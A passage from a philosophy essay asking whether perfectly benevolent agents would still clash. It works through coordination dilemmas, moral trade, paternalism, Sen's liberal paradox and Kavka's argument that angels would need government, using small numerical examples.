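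The poorer person prefers to keep 75, and the richer person prefers that both give half. If both give half, the poorer person is worse off than if both were selfish. These two people care about their own payoffs, so the model is only an analogy for Ada and Mo. But it suggests that two benevolent agents could agree to treat everyone the same and still disagree about what that means.

### Parents who put their own children first

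Some moral views give different aims to people who all accept them. Common-sense morality, for instance, gives parents special duties to their own children. Parfit (1979) argued in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* that when everyone fulfils such duties, the result can be worse for all the people to whom the duties are owed.

Suppose Maria teaches French and Tom teaches maths. Maria's daughter is struggling with maths and Tom's son with French. Each parent has one free afternoon a week. An afternoon with their own child is worth 2 to that child, and an afternoon with the other's child is worth 3. These payoffs are illustrative, and the daughter's benefit is listed first.

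| | Tom teaches his son | Tom teaches Maria's daughter |
|---|---|---|
| **Maria teaches her daughter** | 2, 2 | 5, 0 |
| **Maria teaches Tom's son** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

If Maria's duty is to do the best she can for her daughter, she should teach her daughter no matter what Tom does, because that always gives her daughter 2 more. Tom should teach his son for the same reason. Each child then gets 2, when each could have had 3. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though neither parent wants anything for themselves.

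In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit calls a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" when, if everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each of them are certain to be achieved less well than if nobody had followed it. Maria and Tom's case fits this definition. Adams (1989) reports that Parfit also examined self-interest and consequentialism, the view that our one ultimate moral aim is for outcomes to be as good as possible. Parfit found that self-interest, consequentialism and common-sense morality were each self-defeating in some way, but that only common-sense morality failed in its own terms as a result.

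Consequentialism avoids the parents' problem because it gives everyone the same aim. In Regan's button case, Whiff and Poof may miss the best result when both do what consequentialism requires, but this is not a counterexample, because they get nothing when both fail to do it.

Parfit concluded that common-sense morality needs revising, so that in such cases all parents should do what is better for all their children. But if Maria alone follows the revised rule, her daughter gets nothing. So Maria needs to be able to count on Tom to follow it too, much as Regan's co-operators need to identify each other. A promise between the two parents would be enough, because common-sense morality also tells people to keep their promises. Such a promise is harder to arrange among thousands of parents who each drive their child to school for safety and so make the roads more dangerous for every child.

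Impartial parents would not face the dilemma, because each would choose the option that does more good (3 rather than 2). The dilemma matters to people who think a perfectly good parent would still put her own child first.

### Donors who wait for each other

Donors can have a similar problem even if their values differ only slightly. The forum post *Philanthropic coordination* describes two donors who share a favourite charity but disagree about the next best. Each hopes the other will fund the favourite. Both may then give to their second choices, leaving the favourite with nothing.

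Suppose the donors are Alice and Bob, and the shared favourite needs one full donation, which both value at 10. Each values a full donation to their own second choice at 6 and to the other's at 2. If Bob funds the favourite while Alice funds her second choice, Alice values the result at 16 and Bob at 12. If both fund their second choices, each values the result at 8. If both fund the favourite, the second donation is wasted and each values the result at 10. Alice does better to fund her second choice whenever she thinks Bob is more than 40% likely to fund the favourite. If each donor thinks the other is 50% likely to fund the favourite, both fund their second choices.

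GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, discusses this as a practical problem in *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014). It points out that such donors have a reason to hide their plans and wait, and suggests that they share their plans and each pay half of what the favourite needs. In the example above, each could then give the other half of their donation to their second choice, and both would value the result at 14.

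GiveWell faced a real case that year, when a donor who used its research but had slightly different values told it of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should receive at most $6.3 million, while the donor thought $8.3 million. If GiveWell had responded by recommending less from other donors, SCI would have received about $6.3 million. If the donor had kept the plan secret until the end of the giving season, SCI would have received about $7.3 million. GiveWell and the donor agreed on a target of $6.8 million, halfway between those two outcomes. GiveWell feared that taking full advantage of the donor's honesty would discourage the donor from sharing plans in future.

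GiveWell took similar care with Good Ventures, a large foundation that it advises. Good Ventures announced its grants first so that other donors' choices between charities would matter. If it had waited for them to give and then topped up each charity to GiveWell's target, those choices would have had almost no effect on how much each charity received.

The forum post *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objects that splitting the bill treats other donors as opponents before they have done anything wrong. Michelle Hutchinson, a reader of GiveWell's post, suggested a more collaborative approach, in which one donor pays for the donors' shared first choice and both decide together where the remaining money should go. Her proposal is better if the donors disagree about the second choice only because they know different things. As she acknowledged, it assumes that they have similar values.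 If their values differ, they will still disagree after pooling their knowledge, and splitting the bill is a reasonable bargain.

### Would well-informed agents come to agree?

Such bargains would be unnecessary if well-informed, well-meaning agents eventually agreed about what is good. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that people probably would not reach such agreement, even under favourable conditions.

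People who expect moral views to converge point to how much people already agree. Most people value health, wealth and freedom, and many moral disputes come from different beliefs about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Moral views on slavery and democracy have also moved in the same direction in much of the world. Better reasoning, perhaps with the help of advanced AI, might resolve many of the remaining disagreements.

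Forethought replies that people agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Agreement may break down once people have plenty of both and must decide what to use them for. If one person wants as much pleasure as possible and another wants to satisfy people's preferences, both will start by curing diseases, but they may end up wanting very different lives for people. Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Modern people also judge the past by modern values, so they would probably see moral progress whichever way values had moved.

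The essay's main argument depends on whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, people may learn them and not care, or avoid learning them because the truth would be demanding. If there are none, people who start with different intuitions have little reason to end up with the same values. Even two people who want to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are most pleasant and what kinds of minds produce them most efficiently. They may also reflect differently, with one trusting intuitions about cases and the other preferring simple principles.

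Much of the first half of this argument doesn't apply to fully benevolent agents. If they want to do whatever is best, they would want to know the moral truth and would act on it. An agent that simply wants to help the poor, and would go on doing so after learning that something else was better, might still resist that truth. The more serious difficulty for benevolent agents is that there may be no objective moral truth, in which case good motives can't determine which starting point they should adopt.

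Agents can often work together without fully agreeing, however. Forethought thinks that when a civilisation decides how to use vast resources, even small differences in values could lose each side most of what it cares about. But Ada and Mo only have to rank two plans. If plan A gave the second patient 3 instead of 2, its sum would be 13 and its product 30, so they would both choose it. They could then treat their patients without settling whether to add or multiply.

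### Moral trade

Agents who continue to disagree can sometimes both gain by trading. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of its examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animal suffering. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks that animals don't matter morally. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul's small sacrifice brings several hundred dollars a year to the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest price.

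People with opposite views can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that defends gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam, which they both support. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then values the two opposing gifts together as much as $500 for their own side. They should still prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

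Maria and Tom could make a moral trade by swapping lessons, since Ord's use of the term includes cases where two people hold the same moral view but each gives special weight to their own family.

Ada and Mo could trade if they had a second pair of patients. Suppose plan A gives this pair 24 and 1, and plan B gives them 5 and 5. Ada strongly prefers plan A (25 against 10), but Mo only slightly prefers plan B (25 against 24). They can agree to use plan B for the first pair and plan A for the second. Ada values this deal at 35 in total, compared with 28.5 for tossing a coin for each pair. If Mo judges each pair by how the patients actually end up and adds the two results, he values the deal at 49 and the coin tosses at 47.

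In another of Ord's examples, two people could achieve much more by spending Sunday afternoon on the same project, but each thinks joining the other's project would be slightly less worthwhile than working alone on their own. If this happens every week, they can take turns. If it happens only once, they can toss a coin, or the person whose project they choose can redirect some of their charitable giving to a cause the other prefers.

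Voters have tried moral trade on a larger scale. In the 2000 US presidential election, some people in swing states wanted to vote for Ralph Nader but preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush. Websites helped them swap votes with Gore supporters in states where the result was not in doubt. The swaps gave Gore votes where they might affect the result, without reducing Nader's share of the national vote, which had to reach 5% for him to receive federal funding. In 2012 the website Repledge planned to take equal donations meant for the two main parties and send the money to charity instead. It closed before making any trades, presumably because of unresolved legal questions.

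### Where moral trade fails

A moral trade can be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Rebecca values $1,000 for gun rights at 10, $1,000 for gun control at −10 and $1,000 for Oxfam at 6, and Christopher has the same values with gun rights and gun control swapped. Without a deal, she gives to gun rights and he gives to gun control, and each values the result at 0. If they agree to give to Oxfam instead and both keep the deal, each values the result at 12. If Rebecca secretly gives to gun rights while Christopher gives to Oxfam, she values the result at 16 and he values it at −4. Each therefore has a moral reason to cheat, whatever the other does.

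Ord notes that most forms of consequentialism would require a person to break such a deal if nothing enforced it and their reputation would not suffer. Someone who thinks breaking a promise is wrong regardless of the consequences would be a safer partner. Rebecca and Christopher could also show each other their receipts, repeat the deal every year, or deposit money that either would forfeit by cheating.

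Ord thinks it is harder to know what people would have done without the deal. Paul might have been about to give up meat anyway, in which case Victoria is paying for nothing. A contract can't establish what he would have done, and even Paul may not know. Ord thinks this risk is lowest in short deals between friends or people of known good character. People might also start doing things that others consider wrong in the hope of being paid to stop.

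The blog post *Counterfactual Trust* raises a related worry about compromise charities. If Rebecca's gift helps meet Oxfam's needs, another donor may decide that Oxfam no longer needs his money and give it to gun control instead. Even if Christopher keeps his word, Rebecca may have helped the cause she opposes.

Agents with certain views also have little to trade with each other. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but believe in different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, because she and Bob each want worship to honour only their own god, and no single act of worship can satisfy both. When the same resources can serve two views, both sides can do well. For example, people who value only pleasure and people who value only wisdom might build a society that is both happy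 and wise.

Agents who can bargain can also threaten each other. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob pays for her projects. Alice need not be selfish, since she may sincerely believe her projects are the best use of his money. Bob may think her threat makes the world worse whether or not he gives in. Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make such threats and so could lose much of what they have to people who make them. A legal system might prevent this, but Forethought doubts that all sides would necessarily agree to an effective one.

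## Helpers who clash over the same person's good

Ada and Mo disagreed about how to weigh one patient against another. Two helpers can also clash over a single person, even if they agree on all the facts about her, because there are two ways to want what is good for somebody.

A helper with preference-based benevolence tries to give a person what she wants, or what she would want if she were well informed. A helper with welfare-based benevolence tries to make her life go well by whatever standard the helper thinks correct, which might be pleasure or a list of goods such as friendship, knowledge and health. The two helpers would usually give the same help, since most people want to be healthy and have friends.

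When people care about something beyond their own lives, what they want can differ from what is best for them. Suppose a retired teacher's friends have collected money to send her on holiday, and she asks them to spend it instead on a scholarship for pupils she will never meet. On most accounts of welfare, the holiday would do more for her. If her friends book it anyway, for her own good, she will be annoyed with them, though she may still prefer the holiday to nothing.

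### Wants that are hard to serve

Strange wants are a problem for helpers who give people whatever they want, although that approach sounds more respectful. John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Most helpers would probably let him count. Now imagine a being that wants only for there to be as many paperclips as possible, whether or not it ever sees them. A welfare-based helper who offers it company and good music is wasting her time. A preference-based helper should make paperclips, which seems kind if the being suffers when they run short. If the being feels nothing, it is harder to see who benefits, although the preference is the same. If there were enough of these beings, a helper who weighed everyone's preferences equally would have to turn hospitals into paperclip factories.

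Hostile wants create a worse problem. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses Bernard Williams's example of a prejudiced majority that finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. If everyone's satisfaction counts, removing the minority might increase the total. R. M. Hare replied that nobody's prejudice is really intense enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang answers that less intense prejudice could still outweigh it if the majority were large enough.

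Chang would count only "personal" preferences, which concern a person's own life, and leave out "external" ones, which concern other people's lives. This excludes the majority's prejudice. The teacher's wish for a scholarship is also external, but Chang would still respect a decision by the teacher to put such a wish ahead of her own comfort, because the comfort is the teacher's to give up.

A helper therefore has to decide by her own standard which of the teacher's wants to serve. How objectionable that is depends partly on whether there are facts about what is good for a person. If there are, the helper may be right about the teacher's good. If there are none, her idea of it is only a preference of her own.

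### Altruism in economics

Economists make a similar distinction by asking what the helper's own utility depends on. A non-paternalistic altruist cares about the other person's utility, however that person comes by it. A paternalistic altruist cares about particular goods that the other person receives, such as food, schooling or safety. In the simplest versions, they maximise:

- non-paternalistic: own consumption + b × the other's utility
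- paternalistic: own consumption + b × the other's safety (or food, or schooling)

A non-paternalistic altruist with $100 to give a poor neighbour would give cash. An altruist who cares about how well the neighbour eats may give $100 of groceries instead, even if the neighbour would rather have $70 in cash.

The distinction matters more when there are two helpers. Two non-paternalistic altruists agree about the neighbour's own life because each adopts the neighbour's ranking of the options. Two paternalistic altruists can clash if they care about different goods, and a paternalistic altruist can also clash with a non-paternalistic one.

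### Two carers and one patient

Edith is 88 and in hospital after a fall. She wants to go home to her flat. Her daughter Leah and son Karl accept a doctor's estimate that her chance of another serious fall within a year is 30% at home and 10% in a care home. They also agree that she would be happier at home. Leah thinks Edith's wish should decide the matter, and Karl thinks her safety should. Leah books transport to the flat. Karl cancels it and reserves a room in the care home, which Leah then cancels.

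A simple model shows how much effort this can waste. Suppose Leah and Karl each think their own plan is 20 units better for Edith than the other's. If Leah spends x hours on the struggle and Karl spends y, Edith goes home with probability x/(x + y). Each hour makes the person who spends it 1 unit worse off. Each of them adds hours until one more would raise Edith's expected benefit, as they see it, by only 1 unit. In equilibrium each spends 5 hours. Edith then has a 50% chance of going home, the same as if they had tossed a coin at the start, but they have used up 10 hours.

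Economists apply the same model to firms that lobby for a licence. The winning firm gets the licence, but neither Leah nor Karl gains anything personally, whoever wins.

The more Leah and Karl care about Edith, the longer they struggle. Each spends 5 hours if they are impartial and count their own time equally with Edith's good. If each counts her good three times as heavily, each spends 15 hours, and together they give up 30 units over a choice that each thinks is worth 20 to Edith. As they approach selflessness, the hours grow until one of them runs out of time. If they cared nothing for Edith, they would spend none. But if the hours come out of time they would otherwise have spent looking after her, more concern doesn't lengthen the struggle, because the choice and the lost care matter more to them in equal proportion. Edith then bears the loss.

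An impartial Karl would value this struggle at zero, because his 50% chance of a result worth 20 is offset by the 10 hours he and Leah spend between them. Letting Edith go home at once is also worth zero to him, so he would lose nothing by giving way at the start, and neither would Leah. A coin toss is worth 10 to each of them, and a compromise such as a trial month at home with an alarm and a night carer might be worth more. They still have to agree on one of these, which is the sort of difficulty that led Kant to doubt that well-meaning people could rely on private judgement alone.

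### Sen's liberal paradox

A common way to stop people fighting over how somebody should live is to give each person the right to decide about her own life. The economist Amartya Sen proved that even a very small right of this kind can conflict with what everybody wants. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) gives the example of a prude, a lewd man and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but would enjoy the prude's discomfort at having to read it even more.

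| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prude** | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| **Lewd man** | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

Sen asks whether society can rank the three options while meeting three conditions:

1. *Individual rights.* At least two people each have the final say between some pair of options. Here, each reader decides between reading the book himself and nobody reading it.
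2. *Unanimity.* If everyone prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher. Economists call this the weak Pareto principle.
3. *Unrestricted preferences.* The method has to work whatever people happen to want.

To respect the lewd man's right, society must rank him reading the book above nobody reading it. To respect the prude's right, it must rank nobody reading the book above the prude reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so to respect their unanimous preference, society must rank the prude reading it above the lewd man reading it. Each option ranks below another, so society has no best choice.

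These two readers are meddlesome, and one of them is a little cruel, but the paradox can also arise between kinder people if they judge each other's good by their own standards. Suppose Vera and Hugo have one copy of a bleak novel and time for only one of them to read it. They agree that it weakens its readers' religious faith. Vera thinks this is bad for anyone, and that the book would do 1 unit of harm to her and 3 to Hugo, who is easily influenced. Hugo thinks doubt is healthy, and that the book would do 1 unit of good to him and 3 to Vera, who has led a sheltered life. Both are impartial, so each adds up the effects on the two of them.

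| | Vera's total | Hugo's total |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody reads it** | 0 | 0 |
| **Vera reads it** | −1 | 3 |
| **Hugo reads it** | −3 | 1 |

Vera now has the prude's ranking and Hugo has the lewd man's, so the paradox arises again even though each wants only what is good for both.

### What each solution gives up

Two early critics, Hillinger and Lapham, accepted that the theorem was valid but disputed its definition of liberalism, as Sen pointed out in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal: Reply*. Later critics proposed many solutions. *Rights and Social Choice* (2008) finds no general agreement about which is correct, though it argues that the theorem reveals no real conflict between rights and unanimity. Since the theorem is valid, every solution has to weaken one of the three conditions. Chang describes four of the proposals below, and the last is the deferential one.

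| Proposal | Condition it weakens | Who reads the novel |
|---|---|---|
| Sen: sometimes disregard a unanimous preference that rests on meddling | Unanimity | Hugo |
| Robert Nozick: rights always come first, and society ranks only the options they leave open | Unanimity | Hugo |
| Peter Bernholz: in some situations, use a rule other than liberalism | Individual rights | Vera |
| Allan Gibbard: people may trade their rights away | Individual rights | Vera, by agreement |
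| Each person accepts the other's standard for the other's life | Unrestricted preferences | Hugo |

Gibbard's proposal has the most obvious appeal, and Chang defends it. Vera would promise to read the novel if Hugo promised not to, and it seems illiberal to stop two adults from making a deal they both want. Sen objected that unanimity then overrides personal rights whenever the two conflict. Chang replies that this happens only when the people who hold those rights care more about something else.

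The deal is still odd for two benevolent people. Compared with letting Hugo read the novel, it leaves each of them worse off by their own standard, because Vera has to read a book she thinks harmful and Hugo misses a book he thinks would do him good. Like the friends who bought each other scotch, each gives something up to do the other a favor that the other doesn't want.

Sen also pointed out that the lewd man can't be sure the prude will read the book. Vera would be even harder to trust, since she thinks it would be best for both of them if she shut the novel in a drawer. Chang regards this as a practical problem that doesn't show the deal would be bad if both parties kept it. That is fair, but if Hugo suspects that Vera won't read the novel, he has good reason to read it himself.

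The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell go further and argue that any principle of fairness, including respect for rights, must sometimes make everyone worse off, and so should carry no weight. Chang answers that a theory can put unanimity first and still use rights to settle cases where people disagree. Leah and Karl's dispute is such a case. They don't both prefer anything that Edith opposes, so giving her the right to choose would not conflict with unanimity.

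The last proposal restricts what people want. Suppose Vera keeps her own standard for her own life but accepts Hugo's standard for his, and Hugo does the same for her. Both now value Hugo's reading the novel at 1, nobody's reading it at 0 and Vera's reading it at −1. They agree completely, and each person's right leads to the option they both prefer. In *Nosy Preferences, Benevolence, and Efficiency*, Dave and Dodds (2012) distinguish benevolence, which is concern for how well off others are, from nosiness, which is having preferences about what others do. Sen made a similar suggestion at the end of the original paper, that liberty may depend less on rules for social choice than on people learning to respect each other's personal choices.

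### Would a benevolent agent simply defer?

If accepting each other's standards works for Vera and Hugo, perhaps any fully benevolent agent would defer to the person it is trying to help. There are good reasons to defer. If Karl let Edith decide, the struggle would end, and other relatives could follow the same rule without starting another struggle. Edith probably also knows things about her life in the flat that her children don't. Karl could still think that her safety matters more. If he is impartial, he loses nothing by giving way at the start, and since he and Leah both know what Edith wants, her wish is a natural way to settle which of them gives way.

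But deference doesn't follow from the meaning of benevolence. Karl thinks a broken hip would be bad for his mother even if she had knowingly risked it. Telling him that a truly benevolent son would defer assumes the preference-based view, which he rejects. Hardly anyone accepts that view without exceptions. For example, a nurse who lets a delirious patient pull out her own breathing tube is not being kind.

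The usual answer is that the nurse should defer to what the patient would want with a clear head. Chang similarly assumes, following Harsanyi, that the preferences in question are "true" ones, not "manifest" ones that rest on mistakes. This works well when the person can correct the mistake. If Edith wrongly believes that the lift in her building is working, either of her children can tell her it isn't and ask again. If she is too confused to take this in, they have to guess what she would say. Leah may guess that Edith would still choose the flat, and Karl that she would choose the care home. They would then be having the same argument as before, though both would now say it was about what Edith truly wants. Evidence such as what she said when a friend faced the same choice can help settle it.

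### When it is unclear what to defer to

Some people have not yet formed the relevant preferences. The Daily Economy's *Adam Smith and Problems with the New Paternalism* quotes Erik Matson, who asks how an outsider can make us better off by our own judgement while we are still discovering our values. He is objecting to paternalism, but his question is also a problem for deference. Suppose one parent wants their six-year-old to practise the violin for two hours a day, and the other wants her to have her afternoons free. The child has no settled view. Her parents could try to defer to the adult she will become, but that depends partly on what they choose. She could become a violinist who is glad she practised or an adult who is glad she had time to play with her friends, so each parent can honestly predict that she will thank them. They could try to keep her options open by waiting until she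 can decide, but waiting makes one option less likely, because few people who start the violin at 18 become concert violinists.

Other preferences change. Suppose a healthy man asks his two sons to refuse treatment for any serious infection if he ever becomes too demented to recognise them. Ten years later he doesn't recognise them, but he enjoys his meals and the garden. He catches pneumonia and asks the nurse for medicine. One son wants to follow his earlier request, while the other wants him to have the medicine he is asking for now. They may cancel each other's instructions, as Leah and Karl did, even though both are trying to do what their father wants.

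A person's preferences can also conflict at a single time. Edith says yes when Leah asks whether she wants to go home, and no when Karl asks whether she wants to be alone at night. Leah and Karl then truthfully report conflicting wishes. Economists have long known that people's choices depend on timing and framing, and the Institute of Economic Affairs' *New Paternalism Meets Older Wisdom* traces both observations to Adam Smith and David Hume. Leah and Karl would do better to ask Edith together, and to have her choose between complete plans that include the nights. If her answer still depends on which plan they describe first, deferring to her won't settle their disagreement.

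An odd difficulty arises when two people defer to each other. Suppose Edith wants only what is best for Leah, and Leah wants only what is best for Edith. Then Edith's utility equals Leah's, and Leah's equals Edith's. Any number satisfies both equations, so they don't determine whether the flat or the care home is better, and each woman waits for the other to say what she would like.

*Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) studies when people who care about each other's utility have definite preferences about who gets what. Romeo and Juliet have definite preferences about how to divide their spaghetti as long as each gives the other's happiness a weight below 1. Edith and Leah don't meet this condition because each gives full weight to the other's utility and none to anything else.

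They can escape this if each first says what would suit her, leaving the other's feelings aside. Suppose living in the flat is worth 4 more to Edith than living in the care home, while the care home would spare Leah long journeys, which is worth 3 to her. The flat is then better for the two of them together. But if Edith is selfless, she may say that the flat is worth only 2 more to her, so that Leah will feel free to choose the care home. An impartial Edith would have no reason to do this, because she would count her own interests as fully as Leah's.

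## Whether perfectly good people would need a government

Leah and Karl could end their struggle by letting an arbitrator decide where Edith should live. Suppose the arbitrator chooses the flat, and Leah stops checking the booking. Karl still thinks the care home would be 20 units better for his mother, and he can cancel the transport with a phone call. Whether good people need a government depends largely on whether he would make that call and, if he would, on what anyone should do about it.

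People with very different politics have shared Madison's view that angels would need no government. Kavka notes that Marxists expect the state to wither away once communism has produced a better kind of person, and that libertarians think government may only stop people from violating each other's rights. Both treat government as a remedy for bad behaviour. Kavka argues that people who never behaved badly would still need a government. Brennan and Freiman's *Why not anarchism?* (2022) sets out his argument in order to reject it.

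### Kavka's quarrelling angels

For Kavka, a government is a group within a society that claims the sole right to use force and is strong enough to maintain that claim, whether or not the claim is justified. A committee that only gives advice is therefore not a government, and neither is an arbitrator whom people obey by choice.

Kavka's angels try their best to find out what is right and do it, but they are fallible. They may disagree about how far a moral principle extends, what its terms mean or how it applies to a particular case. They also differ in how much they value agreement. An angel who valued it above everything would be like Caspar Milquetoast, a comic-strip character whose main goal is to avoid quarrels. Other angels think some things are worth a quarrel, and Kavka does not count this as a moral fault.

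He calls angels who settle disputes by compromise "compromisers", and those who settle only on their own terms "uncompromisers". Suppose two angels disagree about how their town should use a piece of land. For illustration, say each rates getting its own way at 4, a compromise at 3, a standoff at 1 and giving way at 0. The ratings reflect how good each angel thinks the result is for everyone, so neither is selfish.

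| | Second angel compromises | Second angel refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **First angel compromises** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First angel refuses** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Refusing to compromise is better whatever the other does, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the one between Rebecca and Christopher over their donations. Kavka adapts a model from the biologist Richard Dawkins and assumes that successful strategies spread. Some angels may switch to them, and those who get their way may end up controlling how the young are educated. He concludes that uncompromisers will inevitably displace compromisers and then be stuck in disputes with each other.

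"Inevitably" is too strong. If the angels regard a standoff as worse than giving way (−1 instead of 1, say), uncompromisers do badly once they are common, because they keep meeting each other. They then spread only until they make up half the population, at which point a quarter of all disputes end in a standoff.

Kavka also considers "avengers", modelled on Dawkins's grudgers, who compromise with anyone who has not refused to compromise with them. Suppose, with the original numbers, that each pair of angels has ten disputes. Two avengers get 30 each, and two uncompromisers get 10 each. When an uncompromiser meets an avenger, the uncompromiser gets 13 and the avenger 9. Avengers therefore do better than uncompromisers once about 6% of the population are avengers. If each pair has only two disputes, that threshold rises to half, so avengers protect compromise better in a village than among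 strangers. Strangers could instead rely on what Kavka calls "guardians", who shun anyone who has refused to compromise, even with somebody else. But kind people may be reluctant to shun anyone, just as altruists in families are reluctant to punish a betrayal.

Kavka thinks a government would do better, for reasons that Brennan and Freiman summarise. An angel who accepts a compromise can expect the other side to keep to it, because the government will enforce it. An angel inclined to hold out risks punishment, but since its opponents face the same threat, it can also count on getting at least part of what it wanted.

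The angels might instead promise in advance to obey an arbitrator. Kavka replies that angels who value something more than agreement and promise-keeping will either refuse to promise or break the promise when that other value is at stake. If somebody forces them to comply, they already have what amounts to a government.

### The case for ideal anarchism

Ideal anarchists think that a fully just society would have no state, even if actual societies need one. Brennan and Freiman collect several versions of this claim. G. A. Cohen held that a truly just society would not have to force anyone to pay taxes for the sake of equality. Jacob Levy points out that if everyone acts justly, there is no crime to justify the state's control of violence. Freiman had argued earlier that we need laws against shoplifting only because some people are tempted to shoplift, and Brennan had argued that an ideal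 capitalist would be too nice to exploit anybody.

All this is plausible for impartial agents, who voluntarily contribute all their money to the common pool. But it doesn't answer Kavka's argument, in which morally perfect people come into conflict even though they aren't greedy.

Brennan and Freiman adapt Cohen's story about friends on a camping trip. The friends have no leader. They inherit some rules from earlier campers and agree on others by discussion. When time is short, a few of them suggest rules and the rest accept them. No one proposes arming two campers with sharp sticks until the friends start to distrust each other.

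John Rawls thought that even people with the same sense of justice would need enforcement, because each is willing to contribute only if enough others will. Brennan and Freiman reply that a contract could give the same assurance. For example, an organiser could ask a thousand people for $100 each towards a $100,000 project and promise everyone who pays a refund plus $10 if too few others join. Impartial people don't need the bonus, because they don't want to let others pay for them, but the refund removes the risk of paying towards a project that fails. Brennan and Freiman add that a state has a similar problem, because a citizen who studies the candidates can't be sure that other voters will do the same.

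They also think good people could settle their quarrels privately. If your neighbour's woodworking disturbs your naps, you can offer to pay her to take up painting. Baseball players and their teams already let private panels settle disputes about what salary is fair. Angels who saw that their stubbornness was driving everyone else to create a state would presumably reconsider. The blog post *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?* says that Kavka's argument depends on a narrow set of conditions. His angels must be morally permitted to fight, with no duty to settle peacefully, while other people must be permitted to stop them and have no better way of doing so than creating a state.

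This is a good objection to the idea that angels would fight over noise. It is weaker when an angel believes that a settlement will gravely harm other people, because the angel would then see giving way as letting that harm happen.

### Rules that good people keep without threats

Some philosophers think angels would need law but not force. Lukina (2026), in *Angels, Demons, Us*, finds this view in the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Raz imagined a "society of angels" whose members have sufficient reason to obey the law without punishments. They would still need a legislature, because they might disagree about values and policies. They would also need courts to interpret the rules, and rules about who compensates for accidental damage. Aquinas thought that people would have needed someone to direct them even if they had never sinned, because many people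 left to themselves pursue different things. Lukina also quotes the legal scholar Larry Alexander, who wrote that law solves the problem that people "are not Gods", rather than the problem that they are not angels.

A rule is self-enforcing if each agent wants to follow it, without needing sanctions, as long as the others do. The standard example is a rule about which side of the road to drive on. Once a legislature announces that everyone should keep left, each driver wants to keep left because the others will. Even a driver who thinks keeping right would be safer has no reason to try it alone.

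Such an announcement would be enough for Whiff and Poof, Ann and Bo, and the ten friends with the expensive hall. It can even settle some disputes about values. If an arbitrator tells Ada and Mo to follow plan B, Ada will follow it even though she prefers plan A, because following plan A alone would leave her patients with nothing.

A decision can also persuade people who disagreed with it. Raz held that an authority is justified when people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by judging for themselves. Suppose five agents vote on an action that is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and their estimates have the same independent errors as in the unilateralist's curse. One agent estimates the action's value at −0.5, so on her own evidence she is 27% confident that it is good. If she then loses the vote by three to two, she should become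 91% confident, and she will go along willingly. But if her estimate had been −2, the same vote would have raised her confidence to only 34%. She would still think the action was probably harmful, and the agents would do better to compare their evidence.

### Rulings that good people have reason to break

The difficult cases are those in which an agent can bring about what it thinks best without anyone's help. Suppose a hospital has one course of a scarce drug and two patients who will die without it, a man of 70 and a girl of 10. An arbitrator everyone has accepted draws lots, and the man wins. The nurse holding the drug thinks it should go to the patient with more years to live. She values saving the girl at 60 and saving the man at 10. She agrees with the arbitrator about the facts and wants nothing for herself, but her benevolence gives her a reason to disobey the ruling, because she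 thinks she can do 50 units more good by breaking it.

Threats work poorly on such a person, so the hospital would do better to lock the drug cabinet. Suppose losing her job would make her 10 units worse off. If she is impartial, she will accept that loss for a gain of 50, and if she is selfless, she will not count it at all. A selfish nurse who didn't care which patient lived would obey to avoid even a small fine.

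Kavka's case for coercion is therefore stronger when a government can prevent disobedience than when it can only punish it afterwards. An angel who knows that resistance will fail has no benevolent reason to resist. Kavka grants that people may not always know that it will fail, because they may not know how strong the government is.

Brennan and Freiman object that people who refuse to compromise would fight over the state. Suppose two parties with opposed moral views hold an election to decide which of them will control it. If the losers would accept the result peacefully, they could also accept the result of a vote without a state. If they would not, the parties would fight over control of the state as well as their original disagreement.

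This overlooks that the losers may accept the election because the police would stop them from resisting, yet ignore a private vote that nobody could enforce. But the objection still applies before anybody has that much power, when each party has the most to gain by seizing it. Brennan and Freiman admit that both sides are speculating here, but they think a tie favours anarchism because coercion is presumptively wrong. Agents who care only about well-being can't use this tiebreaker, since for them coercion is bad only if its effects are.

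### Would a duty to respect fair procedures help?

The nurse might obey the ruling because she thinks people ought to respect fair procedures. According to the legal philosopher John Finnis, a reason to accept a scheme one thinks misguided is that other people have accepted, or will accept, legal burdens that benefit oneself. Lukina suggests that, as a matter of fairness, this might matter even to morally perfect people.

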